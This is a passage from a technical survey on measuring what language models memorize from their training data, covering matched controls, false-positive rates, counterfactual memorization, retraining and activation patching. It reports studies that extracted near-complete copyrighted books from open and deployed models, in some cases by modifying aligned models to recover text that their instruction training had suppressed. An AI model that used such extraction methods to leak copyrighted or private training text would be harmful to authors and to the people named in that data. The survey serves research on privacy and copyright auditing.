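| Control 3 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.401 | |
| Candidate C | 10⁻¹² | 0.553 | 0.4 |
| Controls 4 to 9 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | above 0.69 | |

With α at 20 percent, K is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the threshold is the second-highest control score, 4 × 10⁻⁵, and candidates A and B pass. With α at 10 percent, K is 1, so the threshold rises to 0.03 and only A passes. With α at 5 percent, K rounds down to zero, so no candidate can pass, however high its score. A 5 percent test needs at least 19 controls.

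The p-values give the same answers:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)

If candidate A were a non-member chosen the same way as the controls, its score would be equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth, so it would have a 1 in 10 chance of coming first. Exposure, the measure for planted numbers, relies on the same reasoning about ranks.

The test also handles "repeat after me" prompts without a special rule. With these prompts, the controls score as high as the candidates, so the threshold rises and few or no candidates pass.

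The guarantee applies to one randomly chosen candidate at a time. Someone who tests 5,000 non-members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent should expect about five false claims. Keeping the chance of any false claim below 5 percent would take about 100,000 controls with the standard correction for multiple tests. The false-positive rate is also an average over possible sets of controls. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1 percent, the true rate exceeds the target for 44 percent of possible sets, but it is at most 0.18 percent for 95 percent of them.

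A bigger problem for individual passages is that the false-positive rate is an average over different kinds of text. Suppose one in 2,000 non-members is a counting list that the model completes almost perfectly. Such lists are too rare to raise a threshold set at 0.1 percent, so nearly every list among the candidates would pass, whether or not it was in the training data. The overall false-positive rate would still be below 0.1 percent, but the rate for lists would be close to 100 percent. The poem in the argument by Zhang, Das and colleagues illustrates the same problem. The test works well for estimating how much of a collection a model has memorized. For a single chosen passage, the evaluator also needs to check whether the controls include enough passages like it.

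### Short and long suffixes on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B. They drew 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Each passage had a 50-token prefix. With greedy completion, they found:

| Suffix length | Members reproduced | False-positive floor |
|---|---|---|
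| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The floor is the rate at which the test would flag non-members. For greedy completion, it is the number of reproduced controls plus one, divided by 5,001. For the short suffixes, the floor is about 24 percent of the rate for members. An experiment on training data alone would have counted all 7.54 percent as memorization. For the long suffixes, the floor comes from a single reproduced control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

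Even shorter suffixes are almost useless for distinguishing members from controls. The model correctly predicted the first token after the prefix for 65 percent of members and 58 percent of controls.

Generation probabilities allow a finer comparison because the threshold can take any value. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent, the threshold was 0.95 for 10-token suffixes and 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ for 50-token ones. Cooper and colleagues estimated how much the model had memorized by subtracting the false-positive rate from the share of members above the threshold. The estimates were 1.06 percent for the short suffixes and 2.64 percent for the long ones, the reverse of the order under greedy completion. Long suffixes provide better evidence of memorization, even though a model reproduces short ones more often.

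If the controls are well matched, these figures are lower bounds on what the model has memorized. They also depend on model size. In a version of the experiment that sampled from the full distribution, the estimate for 50-token suffixes was 2.74 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 3.7 percent for both larger models, at a false-positive rate of 0.08 percent.

### Four pairs of books

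Cooper and colleagues compared a book from Llama 3.1's training data with one that the same writer published after the training cutoff. They moved a window through each book about ten characters at a time and calculated the probability of each 50-token suffix given the 50 tokens before it. They set the threshold at the highest probability in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the last column of the table gives the share of the older book's characters that lie in at least one suffix above that threshold.

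| Book in the training data | Newer book by the same writer | Threshold | Share above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

In *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, only one window scored above the threshold, and the two books' scores overlapped almost completely. The method therefore doesn't flag every older book.

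The thresholds for books don't come with a false-positive rate. Each is the highest score in one book, and neighbouring windows share most of their text, so their scores aren't independent. The highest scores varied by a factor of a million across the four newer books, and a fifth book might score higher. The main findings don't depend on windows that score just above the thresholds, though. When Cooper and colleagues raised each threshold by a factor of 100,000, the shares for the first three books fell only to 55.6, 46.4 and 28.4 percent.

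### The thresholds as losses

Each threshold corresponds to a mean loss of −ln(threshold) divided by the number of tokens. For a 10-token suffix with a threshold of 0.95, the mean loss is 0.051 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.005.

| Text and model | Suffix | Threshold | Mean loss | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B | 10 tokens | 0.95 | 0.005 | about 0.1% |
| Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B | 50 tokens | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.23 | about 0.1% |
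| *The Da Vinci Code*, Llama 3.1 70B | 50 tokens | 10⁻²¹ | 0.97 | not available |
| *The Hunger Games*, Llama 3.1 70B | 50 tokens | 10⁻²⁷ | 1.24 | not available |

No single loss value marks memorization, because the threshold depends on how predictable similar text is for the same model. A mean loss of 0.1 is low enough to support a claim of memorization for a 50-token Wikipedia suffix, but not for a 10-token one. A loss of 0.5 would be unremarkable for a Wikipedia passage, but in *The Da Vinci Code* it is far lower than any loss in the newer novel.

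Length matters because many ordinary passages contain ten easily predicted tokens in a row, such as the rest of a long name, but few contain 50. The kind of text also matters, because Wikipedia has more standard wording than a novel. The thresholds also vary with the model. For *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the threshold was 10⁻²⁴ (1.11 nats per token) with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 10⁻³⁶ (1.66 nats per token) with the 8-billion-parameter one.

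All these probabilities assume top-k sampling with k = 40, which rescales the probabilities of the 40 most likely tokens so that they sum to one. The ordinary loss would therefore be somewhat higher than the table shows. For 89.6 percent of the 50-token Wikipedia controls, the generation probability was zero because at least one token ranked outside the top 40, though such a suffix can still have a fairly low ordinary loss. The same restriction applies to the members, so the comparison remains fair, but the thresholds are unsuitable as cut-offs for loss values from another program.

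### Imperfect and contaminated controls

The Wikipedia members and controls come from different years, as in the WikiMIA benchmark. The gap is smaller here, but Das and colleagues found that even a one-month gap can help a classifier that never uses the model tell members from non-members. If text about 2024 is harder to predict just because it is newer, the controls score too low, so the threshold is too low and the real false-positive rate is higher than stated. Running a text-only classifier on the two groups would give some idea of how much they differ.

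Some texts have no good controls. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so an evaluator would have to use other mysteries or general English prose. Cooper and colleagues accept such comparisons as long as the researchers describe the controls and limit their claims accordingly.

Contaminated controls cause the opposite error. In the match-report example, suppose control 1 is a standard club notice that was online before the cutoff. The model may have memorized it, so it doesn't belong among the non-members. Without it, eight controls remain, their highest score is 4 × 10⁻⁵, and candidate B passes at a false-positive rate of 1 in 9.

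In the Wikipedia experiment, 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff, and ten of these were among the highest scorers. Removing all 12 raised the estimated share of memorized passages from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at the strictest possible false-positive rate, about 0.02 percent. Those controls had hidden most of the memorization that the test could detect at that rate. Cooper and colleagues make the same objection to researchers who found that models complete text even after it was removed from the training data, since near-duplicates may remain.

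Newer books also quote older works. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model has surely seen. Cooper and colleagues removed such passages from the newer books, after a person confirmed each one, but left the older books untouched. A memorized quotation from Poe in an older book would therefore count towards that book's memorized share, even if the model had learned the words from another source.

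### Memorized but out of reach

A sequence with a probability of 10⁻²¹ can be memorized without posing any practical risk that the model will output it. If the probability on each attempt is p, the chance of producing the sequence at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small, it takes about 3 ÷ p attempts to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If p is 10⁻²¹, that is 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

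Cooper and colleagues therefore propose counting text as "extractable memorization" only if it scores above the matched threshold and the model has a high chance of producing it within a realistic number of attempts. "Please do not hesitate to contact us" would fail the first requirement if the controls end the same way, even though the model produces it easily.

They use 100,000 attempts as an example of a realistic limit. To be extractable within that limit, a 50-token passage needs a probability of at least about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per attempt, or a mean loss of at most 0.21 nats per token. By that standard, 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, although 68.5 percent counts as memorized. Most of the memorized text has a mean loss between 0.21 and 0.97, so a search for near-zero loss would miss it, as would any practical attempt to generate it.

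Which passages fall into each category depends on the decoding method. Counting near-verbatim versions raises the extractable share to 18.7 percent. Using about as much computation as 20 samples, beam search also recovered near-verbatim passages that ordinary sampling would not reliably produce in 100,000 attempts. These passages cover 2.3 percent of the book.

### Whole books from open and deployed models

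In their larger study of 200 books and 14 open models, Cooper and colleagues used a fixed probability cut-off of 0.001. By this standard, most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers could generate nearly the whole Harry Potter book from its first few words without random sampling. The later comparisons suggest that the cut-off is very strict for novels, since even the highest-scoring passage in the newer Dan Brown book had a probability about 10¹⁸ times smaller than the cut-off.

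*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports similar results for deployed commercial models. The researchers tested fourteen books on four models. The books they extracted almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet included two still in copyright, again *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. A model could not plausibly reproduce an entire novel just because the text is generally predictable. The study used different settings for each model, so its results can't be used to rank the models by how well they resist extraction, and fourteen books are too few to estimate how common such cases are.

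A larger study has led to a dispute about what counts as extraction. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested modified versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books. It reports that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of a book, and that the longest single passage exceeded 460 words. To calculate the percentages, the researchers generated 100 outputs for each excerpt of 300 to 500 words. They counted a word in the book as reproduced if it was part of a run of five or more words that appeared in any of those outputs.

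In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) accepts the long passages as extraction but rejects the percentages. Researchers usually count a match as extraction only if it is at least 50 tokens long, which Cooper puts at about 37 words. At a mean loss of 1 nat per token, a model produces a given seven-token phrase about once in 1,100 attempts, but a given 50-token passage about once in 5 × 10²¹. A model whose outputs total 100 times the length of the book will therefore produce many short matches without having memorized anything.

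The prompts may also have revealed part of the answer, because each one contained a detailed summary of the excerpt. In an example Cooper invented, a model given a summary that mentions Frodo, Sam and a marsh could write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorized the sentence. Liu and colleagues excluded runs of five words that also appeared in the prompt, but this doesn't remove phrases that the model assembled from separate words in the prompt.

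The study's data support much of this criticism. In the larger of its two main experiments, the models covered 48.5 percent of a book on average, but 77 percent of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6 percent were in matches of 50 words or more, which is roughly 3 percent of the text. The unmodified GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row, yet it still covered 7.4 percent on average.

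Some individual results are much stronger. With GPT-4o, matches of 50 words or more covered 68.9 percent of *Coraline*, which neither chance nor the summaries could plausibly explain. Liu and colleagues also compared the books with unrelated books and with the outputs generated for those unrelated books, and report that chance matches fall well below their main results. That comparison tests whether common phrases explain the matches, but not whether information in the summaries does. Cooper recommends running the whole procedure, including the summaries, on books published after the models were trained, which would test both explanations.

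Liu and colleagues found that coverage of the books was strongly correlated across the three models (at least 0.90), and they attribute this to shared training data. This is plausible for the long matches. For the short ones, the correlation could also arise because some books contain more common phrases than others or have summaries that reveal more.

### When extraction fails

A successful extraction can be strong evidence of memorization if the controls are good, but a failed one is only weak evidence against it, because the result depends heavily on the prompt and the settings. Carlini and colleagues prompted a 6-billion-parameter model with passages from its training data, many of which occurred there repeatedly. The model completed 33 percent of them when given 50 tokens of context and 65 percent when given 450.

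Training a model to act as an assistant can also hide memorized text. Liu and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce much of the text of the books they tested, while the version trained to follow instructions reproduced very little. They recovered most of the missing text from a modified copy of that version, so the training had not removed it.

For diffusion language models, the result also depends on how many tokens the model fills in at each step. In an example from *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA got an email address from its training data wrong when it filled in all the missing tokens at once, but got it right when it filled them in over several steps. Luo and colleagues prove that filling in fewer tokens at each step can't lower the chance of exact recovery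 if the model fills in the tokens in a fixed order and more correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder to predict.

Failed extraction is even weaker evidence that a text was absent from the training data. Llama 3.1's training data included *Killer Instinct*, but only one window in the book scored above the threshold. A publisher relying on this test would probably have concluded that the developer hadn't used the book.

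## Models trained with and without a given text

Measuring counterfactual memorization requires knowing how well a model would have predicted a text without training on it. The tests described so far estimate this from another model, another text or a calculation. An extraction test without controls instead assumes that the model could not have produced the passage without training on it, as Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*. That assumption is reasonable for a long, complex passage but not for a short or simple one. The direct approach is to train a model without the text and measure its loss on the text. This takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for methods that need less.

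### Hundreds of models on random subsets

Training one model with a text and one without it is an unreliable test of memorization. Two runs on identical data differ because each starts from different random weights and usually processes the data in a different order. This variation can easily hide the effect of a single text. An evaluator would also need to train a new model for every text. Zhang and colleagues, who brought counterfactual memorization to language models, solve both problems by training many models on random subsets of the data. Each text is in the training data of some models but not others, so the same models can be used to score every text.

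Here is a small invented case with four models and two texts. The losses are in nats per token.

| Model | Trained on | Loss on text A | Loss on text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | A only | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | B only | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | neither | 2.9 | 0.5 |

Text A has an average loss of 3.0 in models that didn't train on it and 1.95 in models that did, so its counterfactual memorization is 1.05. For text B, the averages are 0.5 and 0.4, so its counterfactual memorization is only 0.1. Text B has a much lower loss than text A in every model, including the one that trained on neither text.

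Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three collections: news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia. Each model had about 112 million parameters and trained on a random quarter of roughly 2.1 million documents, so any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of the other 300. Training the 400 models for each collection took as much computation as training 100 models on all the documents. To check whether 400 models were enough, they compared the rankings produced by separate groups of models. With 96 models in each group, the rankings already agreed closely.

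The scores are differences in accuracy, the share of tokens a model guesses correctly. The news models guessed 47.6 percent of tokens correctly in documents they had trained on and 31.1 percent in held-out documents. The average training document should therefore score about 0.165, so a document that scores 0.1 is below average.

### What scored high and low

Unusual text scored highest, including tables, lists, passages in capitals and pages that mix languages. A soup recipe with a long list of quantities scored 0.58. Reports of specific events came next, including one about a suspended Texas student, which scored 0.28. Templated text scored lowest. On Wikipedia, this included many entries for places in Virginia that differ only in the names of the place and its county. Among the web pages, a site's nearly identical pages for every US zip code scored very low.

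Zhang and colleagues also added the two accuracies for each text to measure how easy it was. The easiest texts had low memorization scores because models that had not trained on them also predicted them well. The hardest texts had low scores because even models that had trained on them could not predict them. Memorization peaked between these extremes. This is a problem when searching for memorized text by ranking documents from the lowest loss upwards, because the easiest texts will tend to come first.

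Near-duplicates of an article lower its score. About 38,000 of the news articles had at least one near-duplicate, and among these the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39, probably because many of the models that had not trained on an article had trained on another version of it. Suppose an article has five near-duplicates, each as useful for predicting it as the article itself. If each model trains on a random quarter of the data, there is a 24 percent chance (0.75⁵) that it trained on none of them, so the article's score falls to about 24 percent of what it would be without them. If each model trained on half the data, the score would fall to 3 percent. Scores from studies that use subsets of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

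Zhang and colleagues use the same models to measure how training on one document affects the prediction of another, which they call counterfactual influence. One news article appeared in the data under two web addresses that differed only in "http" and "https". Training on one copy raised accuracy on both copies by 0.378. Two websites also published nearly identical versions of a report about Pope Benedict, and training on one version raised accuracy by 0.165 on that version and 0.121 on the other.

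The scores are probably higher than they would be for a typical large language model. Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 epochs, but accuracy on held-out text began to fall at around epoch 5. By the end, models that had never trained on a document predicted it worse than they had earlier, which widened the gap between them and the models that had trained on it. Contextual memorization avoids this problem by using the control model's best epoch. Each model also learned general patterns from only a quarter of the data.

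Lesci and colleagues object that an average over hundreds of models describes what models of that kind tend to memorize, but may not hold for any particular model. This matters in a dispute about a specific commercial model, which may have trained on the document early or late in training.

### A single pair of models

The smallest version of this design uses two models. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits a collection randomly into halves and trains one model on each half with the same recipe. For each text in the collection, the model trained on it is the target and the other is the reference. The text's score is the reference's loss on it minus the target's loss.

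They prove that this score is an unbiased estimate of counterfactual memorization for models trained on half the data. Over many repetitions of the random split and the training, the average score would approach the true value. A single score may be far from that value because it also depends on which other texts landed in each half and on randomness in each training run.

Suppose that chance differences between runs give a text's loss a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per token. The difference in loss between two models then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, which is small enough to detect an effect of 1 nat, such as text A's. Banaei and colleagues found an average effect of 0.022 nats for one exposure in pretraining. Measuring an effect that small on a single text, with a standard error half its size, would take about 165 pairs of models. Banaei and colleagues could use far fewer models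 because they averaged over thousands of documents, which gives a precise average but little information about any one document.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use their pairs to study fine-tuning. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on invented job applications, each with a portal number calculated from other details in the file. They then tested for signs that the model had memorized the portal number, giving it only the applicant's name and application number. When the rule for calculating the number was a simple lookup table, the model learned the rule within a few epochs and had memorized almost none of the numbers by the time its loss on held-out data was lowest. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model memorized more of them. The files were otherwise identical, so the difference came from whether the model could learn the rule.

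They also found that memorization kept rising up to about ten times the number of epochs that minimized the loss on held-out data. If the same holds for training from scratch, the 60 epochs that Zhang and colleagues used would have brought memorization close to its maximum.

Influence functions avoid training a second model. They estimate how a model's weights would change if one text were removed from the training data, using the gradient of the loss on that text and the curvature of the training loss around the final weights. Lesci and colleagues explain that the approximation requires a strictly convex loss and a model that has converged. Language models usually meet neither condition, so the estimates can be badly biased.

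### Comparing checkpoints from one training run

Lesci and colleagues avoid retraining by using checkpoints that developers save during training. They compare a model's loss on a batch of text before and after the model trained on it. Some of that drop comes from the model getting better at predicting text in general, so they subtract the drop over the same period on text the model never trained on. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

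Take these invented losses, in nats per token:

| | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch the model trained on | 2.80 | 2.55 | 0.25 |
| Text it never trained on | 2.78 | 2.74 | 0.04 |

effect of training on the batch = 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21

Looking only at the batch would give 0.25, which includes the general improvement. Comparing only the final losses would give 2.74 − 2.55 = 0.19, which is too low because the batch was slightly harder to begin with.

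The method rests on an assumption called parallel trends. It says that if the model had not trained on the batch, its loss on the batch would have dropped by as much as its loss on the untouched text. The two sets of text don't need to be equally difficult. But suppose the batch was mostly computer code, the untouched text was mostly news, and the model was improving at code by 0.10 nats over this period. The true effect would then be 0.15, and the other 0.06 would come from the model getting better at code. If the developer assigned texts to batches and to the untouched set at random, parallel trends should hold on average. (The method also assumes that training on a batch has no effect before it happens.)

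Parallel trends is an assumption about averages, so the 0.21-nat drop is an average over the batch. The model might have learned a little about every text, or it might have learned a lot about one text in ten, with a drop of 2.1 nats each, and nothing about the rest.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The public checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, so they treated all the text used in training between two consecutive checkpoints as one group. They sampled 100 sequences from each group, and another 2,000 from the validation set as text the models had not trained on.

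- The effect at the first checkpoint after exposure was larger early in training and roughly followed the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.
- Part of the effect then faded, and the remainder levelled off after about 25,000 further steps. In a graph that Potts reproduces, the effect of text from around step 60,000 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model peaks at about 0.06 and settles at a quarter to a third of that.
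- More of the effect lasted in larger models. In the 70-million-parameter model, no lasting effect was statistically significant.
- At the end of the first pass through the data, the effect was strongest for the most recent text. For many earlier groups it was no longer significant.

The effect may remain even if a test on 100 sequences gives a non-significant result. The training-order tests by Kuditipudi and colleagues use up to a million sequences, so they can detect much weaker effects.

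The pattern over training was similar across model sizes, so Lesci and colleagues could predict it for the 12-billion-parameter model from one with 410 million. However, their results conflict with the original Pythia paper, which found memorized sequences spread evenly through training. Potts suggests that the paper's test hid the effect of training order because it required exact reproduction. This is plausible, since training can lower the loss on a text by a few hundredths of a nat without making the model better able to reproduce it.

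### Branching from a checkpoint

A researcher who can continue training from a checkpoint can compare a model trained on a given text with one that wasn't. Huang and colleagues continue training two copies of a Pythia checkpoint. The control model gets the original data, and the treatment model gets the same data in the same order, with a few sequences replaced by new ones. Any systematic difference in how the two models predict a new sequence comes from the replacements.

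Continuing to train an existing model takes far less computation than training one from scratch. Training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a million more examples took about 16 hours on one A100 graphics processor. But this method measures only what the model learns from the new text at that stage of training.

The researchers took 100 sequences of 256 tokens from material published after the Pile's cutoff, including news, Wikipedia articles and code in new programming languages. They checked that none shared more than 50 characters in a row with the Pile. They also made a version of each sequence with its tokens shuffled. To measure memorization, they prompted the model with many pieces of a sequence and recorded the longest run of tokens it continued correctly.

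#### After a single exposure

To test the effect of a single exposure, Huang and colleagues put a sequence in the first batch and tracked the model over the next 200 steps. With 128 sequences in a batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce about 12 tokens in a row on average at its peak, compared with about 5 for shuffled sequences. It reproduced longer stretches of text when batches were smaller, because each sequence then had more influence on the update.

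The conditions made memorization easier than it would be in real pretraining. The new sequence made up 1/128 of its batch, while a passage of the same length would have been about 1/9,400 of a batch in Pythia's original training. The learning rate was also about twice the original rate at that point. The researchers also reset the optimizer, which they say gives the first few batches too much influence. If the model couldn't memorize the text under these conditions, models of this size are very unlikely to memorize arbitrary long passages after seeing them once in pretraining.

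A single exposure can still leave a clear trace in the loss. Potts shows a later experiment by Jing Huang, the lead author of the injection study, with OLMo 2 7B:

| Steps after exposure | Loss with the text in training | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 2.74 | about 2.74 |
| 25 | about 2.48 | 2.73 to 2.76 |
| 50 to 200 | 2.50 to 2.55 | 2.73 to 2.76 |

The model had learned about 0.26 nats per token by step 25 and retained about 0.2 later on. At a loss of 2.5, it would still generate a given 50-token passage with a probability of only around 10⁻⁵⁴. Neither an extraction test nor a search for low loss would detect that the model had trained on the passage, and the effect shows up only in a comparison with the model trained without it.

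This effect is about ten times the 0.022 nats that Banaei and colleagues measured, so 0.2 nats shouldn't be taken as typical. The graph covers only the first 200 steps after exposure, and the size of the drop probably depends on the batch size and learning rate. In both the graph and the injection study, memorization takes at least 25 steps to peak. Huang and colleagues suggest that the delay comes from momentum in the optimizer, which carries part of each update into later steps. The estimates by Lesci and colleagues probably miss this peak because they use checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

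#### Repetition and better models

Models had to train on longer passages repeatedly to reproduce them. Huang and colleagues estimated that the median sequence Pythia 6.9B memorized from its training data appeared about 9 times per million training sequences, or nearly 900 times in all. For the 160-million-parameter model, the median was closer to 4,000 occurrences.

The researchers also started from checkpoints saved after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps and inserted the same sequences at the same rate. Later checkpoints memorized longer passages. The 2.8-billion-parameter model memorized more after 20 exposures than the 160-million-parameter model after 40. The researchers conclude that better language models memorize more.

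Part of this improvement may come from measuring memorization by the length of the longest correct run. That run includes tokens the model could have predicted without training on the text, and a better model can predict more of them. In one set of memorized sequences, the control model correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the treatment model reproduced. Excluding such tokens, or comparing the change in loss instead, would show how much of the improvement comes from memorization.

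#### Shuffled text

The results for shuffled sequences depend on the measure used. In all but one case, the models reproduced shorter runs of shuffled text than of ordinary text. But for the shuffled sequences they did memorize, perplexity fell faster than for the originals.

Consider two tokens with invented losses:

| Token | Loss in the control model | Loss in the treatment model | Drop | Probability after training on it |
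|---|---|---|---|---|
| From shuffled text | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5% |
| From ordinary text | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 82% |

The treatment model learned much more about the shuffled token than about the ordinary one, but it will rarely output the shuffled token and will usually get the ordinary one right. A test based on exact reproduction therefore favours text the model could already partly predict, while counterfactual memorization measured in loss is higher for text the model could not have predicted.

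### Deleting text and retraining

Researchers can also delete text from the training data and train again from scratch. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that retrained models still completed up to 40 percent of the deleted sequences after every exact copy was removed. The models completed about 1 percent after the removal of every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with one of those sequences. Researchers can use one retrained model as the comparison for all the deleted sequences, but each new rule for what to delete requires another full training run.

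The share of deleted sequences that models could still complete was fairly stable from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Besides the comparison with GPT-2 XL, Liu and colleagues checked whether a model trained on a separate part of the web collection could complete these sequences, and whether Gemini 1.5 Pro classified them as patterns. Both checks supported the finding that a stricter filter leaves a larger share of simple patterns. The researchers found no case of "creative generalization", their term for a model producing a deleted text without relying on similar text or a recognizable pattern.

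The models could no longer complete at least 60 percent of the sequences. Most of these completions probably depended on exact copies, although some may have failed because of ordinary variation between training runs. Retraining on the unchanged data would show how many sequences the models fail to complete by chance.

*Train Once, Answer All* reduced the compute needed for retraining by running many experiments within a single pretraining run, including an exact-deletion test with 1,000 sequences.

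### What counts as the same text

Liu and colleagues describe the surviving sequences as text that the models were not explicitly trained on. Cooper and colleagues deny that this makes a successful completion poor evidence of memorization. Their definition of membership allows for small edits, and the experiment left near-duplicates in the training data, so many of the "deleted" sequences were still members of it. A model that completes one of these sequences has therefore memorized it.

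The two groups mostly agree about what happened. Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates for every surviving sequence they checked after exact deletion. *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025) describes completion as strong evidence of membership in a looser sense. The groups disagree about when two passages count as the same text, and the answer depends heavily on the rule used. The table shows whether a 50-token passage still counts as a member after every exact copy is deleted, depending on what remains in the training data.

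| What remains | Exact match | Shares five tokens in a row | Within five token edits | Could the model learn the wording from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy with one comma changed | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A copy with every fifth token changed | no | no | no (ten edits) | most of it |
| A copy in random capitals | no | almost certainly not | no | yes |
| For a counting list, only lists of other numbers | no | no | no | no, only the rule |

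The copy in random capitals is based on another experiment by Liu and colleagues. They changed the case of random letters in recent articles, so that "This is a string" might become "THIS Is A stRing". A reader would recognize the sentence immediately, but the tokenizer splits it into different tokens from the original. After fine-tuning on many such versions, models could complete the original passage, apart from differences in case. Comparing texts by an edit distance that ignores case would identify these versions as copies, but not a paraphrase or a translation.

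For the roughly 39 percent of sequences that survived exact deletion but not the five-token filter, the conclusion depends on which rule is used. Someone who removed only exact copies would conclude that the model doesn't need the text in its training data, but with the stricter filter they would conclude that it needs the text or something that overlaps with it. Both results can be correct because the stricter filter also removes text that only partly matches.

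Cooper and colleagues are right that the surviving completions don't undermine extraction as evidence of memorization. Their edit-distance rule is better than exact matching for ordinary web data, where spacing and punctuation often vary slightly. Liu and colleagues claim more broadly that any rule based on overlapping text can fail, and their fine-tuning experiments support this. But they built the fine-tuning datasets to defeat such rules, so the results don't show how often a model trained on ordinary data learns a passage from sources that no reasonable edit distance would match. Measuring that would require deleting every near-duplicate within a stated edit distance, retraining, and checking whether the passages the model still completes are more than patterns.

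## Interventions on a model's internal activations and weights

Retraining a model without a text shows whether it needs to train on that text to predict it, but not how it makes the prediction. To study how, researchers change a trained model's activations or weights and check whether its output changes. These tests can help distinguish copying a phrase from the prompt from recalling it from training, since both can produce the same loss. If the model copied the phrase, disabling the attention heads that do the copying should raise the loss on it. If the model stored the phrase in its weights, removing the relevant weights should raise the loss on that phrase and affect little else.

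### Causal tracing

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at every token position. Each layer takes this list as input and adds to it the outputs of its attention heads and its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately.

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where a model stores facts. It has four steps, shown here with a simple fact:

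1. Run the model on "Vienna is the capital of" and save all its activations. The model predicts "Austria".
2. Add random noise to the input representation of "Vienna" and run the model again. "Austria" becomes much less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the saved activations, at one position and one layer.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability comes back.

Suppose "Austria" has a probability of 0.90 in the first run, 0.05 in the noisy run and 0.56 after the restoration. Restoring the activation recovers 0.51 of the lost 0.85, or 60 percent, so the activation must carry much of the information the later layers need to produce the answer.

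An interchange intervention usually inserts an activation from a different input into an ordinary run to check whether the model still gives the same answer. This tests whether the model can do without the original activation, whereas restoring an activation tests whether it is enough to bring the answer back. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) treats both as forms of activation patching.

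Neither test shows where the model learned the fact. Thousands of web pages name Vienna as Austria's capital, and the results would probably be much the same if any one of them had been missing from the training data.

### The first sentence of Harry Potter

Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to find out which tokens of a memorized passage depend on the prompt. One of their examples is the first sentence of the first Harry Potter book, which is in the Pile. It begins "Mr and Mrs Dursley, of number four, Privet Drive" and ends "perfectly normal, thank you very much". Take everything before "perfectly" as the prompt. To test the token "thank":

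1. Give the model the prompt and the words it has generated so far, "perfectly normal,". It predicts "thank".
2. Run the same model on a random text from the Pile and save its activations.
3. Choose a position in the prompt, such as the name "Dursley", and a layer. Replace the residual stream there with the one saved from the same position and layer of the random text.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation, and check whether the model still predicts "thank".
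5. Repeat this for every position in the prompt and every layer, with many random texts.

Some of these replacements change the model's prediction of "thank", so that prediction depends on the prompt. None of them change its prediction of "much", because the model can predict that word from just the words it has already generated, "thank you very".

The score for a token is the largest share of replacements, at any one location, that change the prediction. If replacing "Dursley" in a middle layer changes "thank" in 92 of 100 trials and no other location does more, "thank" scores 0.92. If no location changes "much" in more than 3 of 100 trials, "much" scores 0.03. (The formula printed in the paper would give the score of the least important location, which contradicts the paper's own statement that the first generated token always scores 1.)

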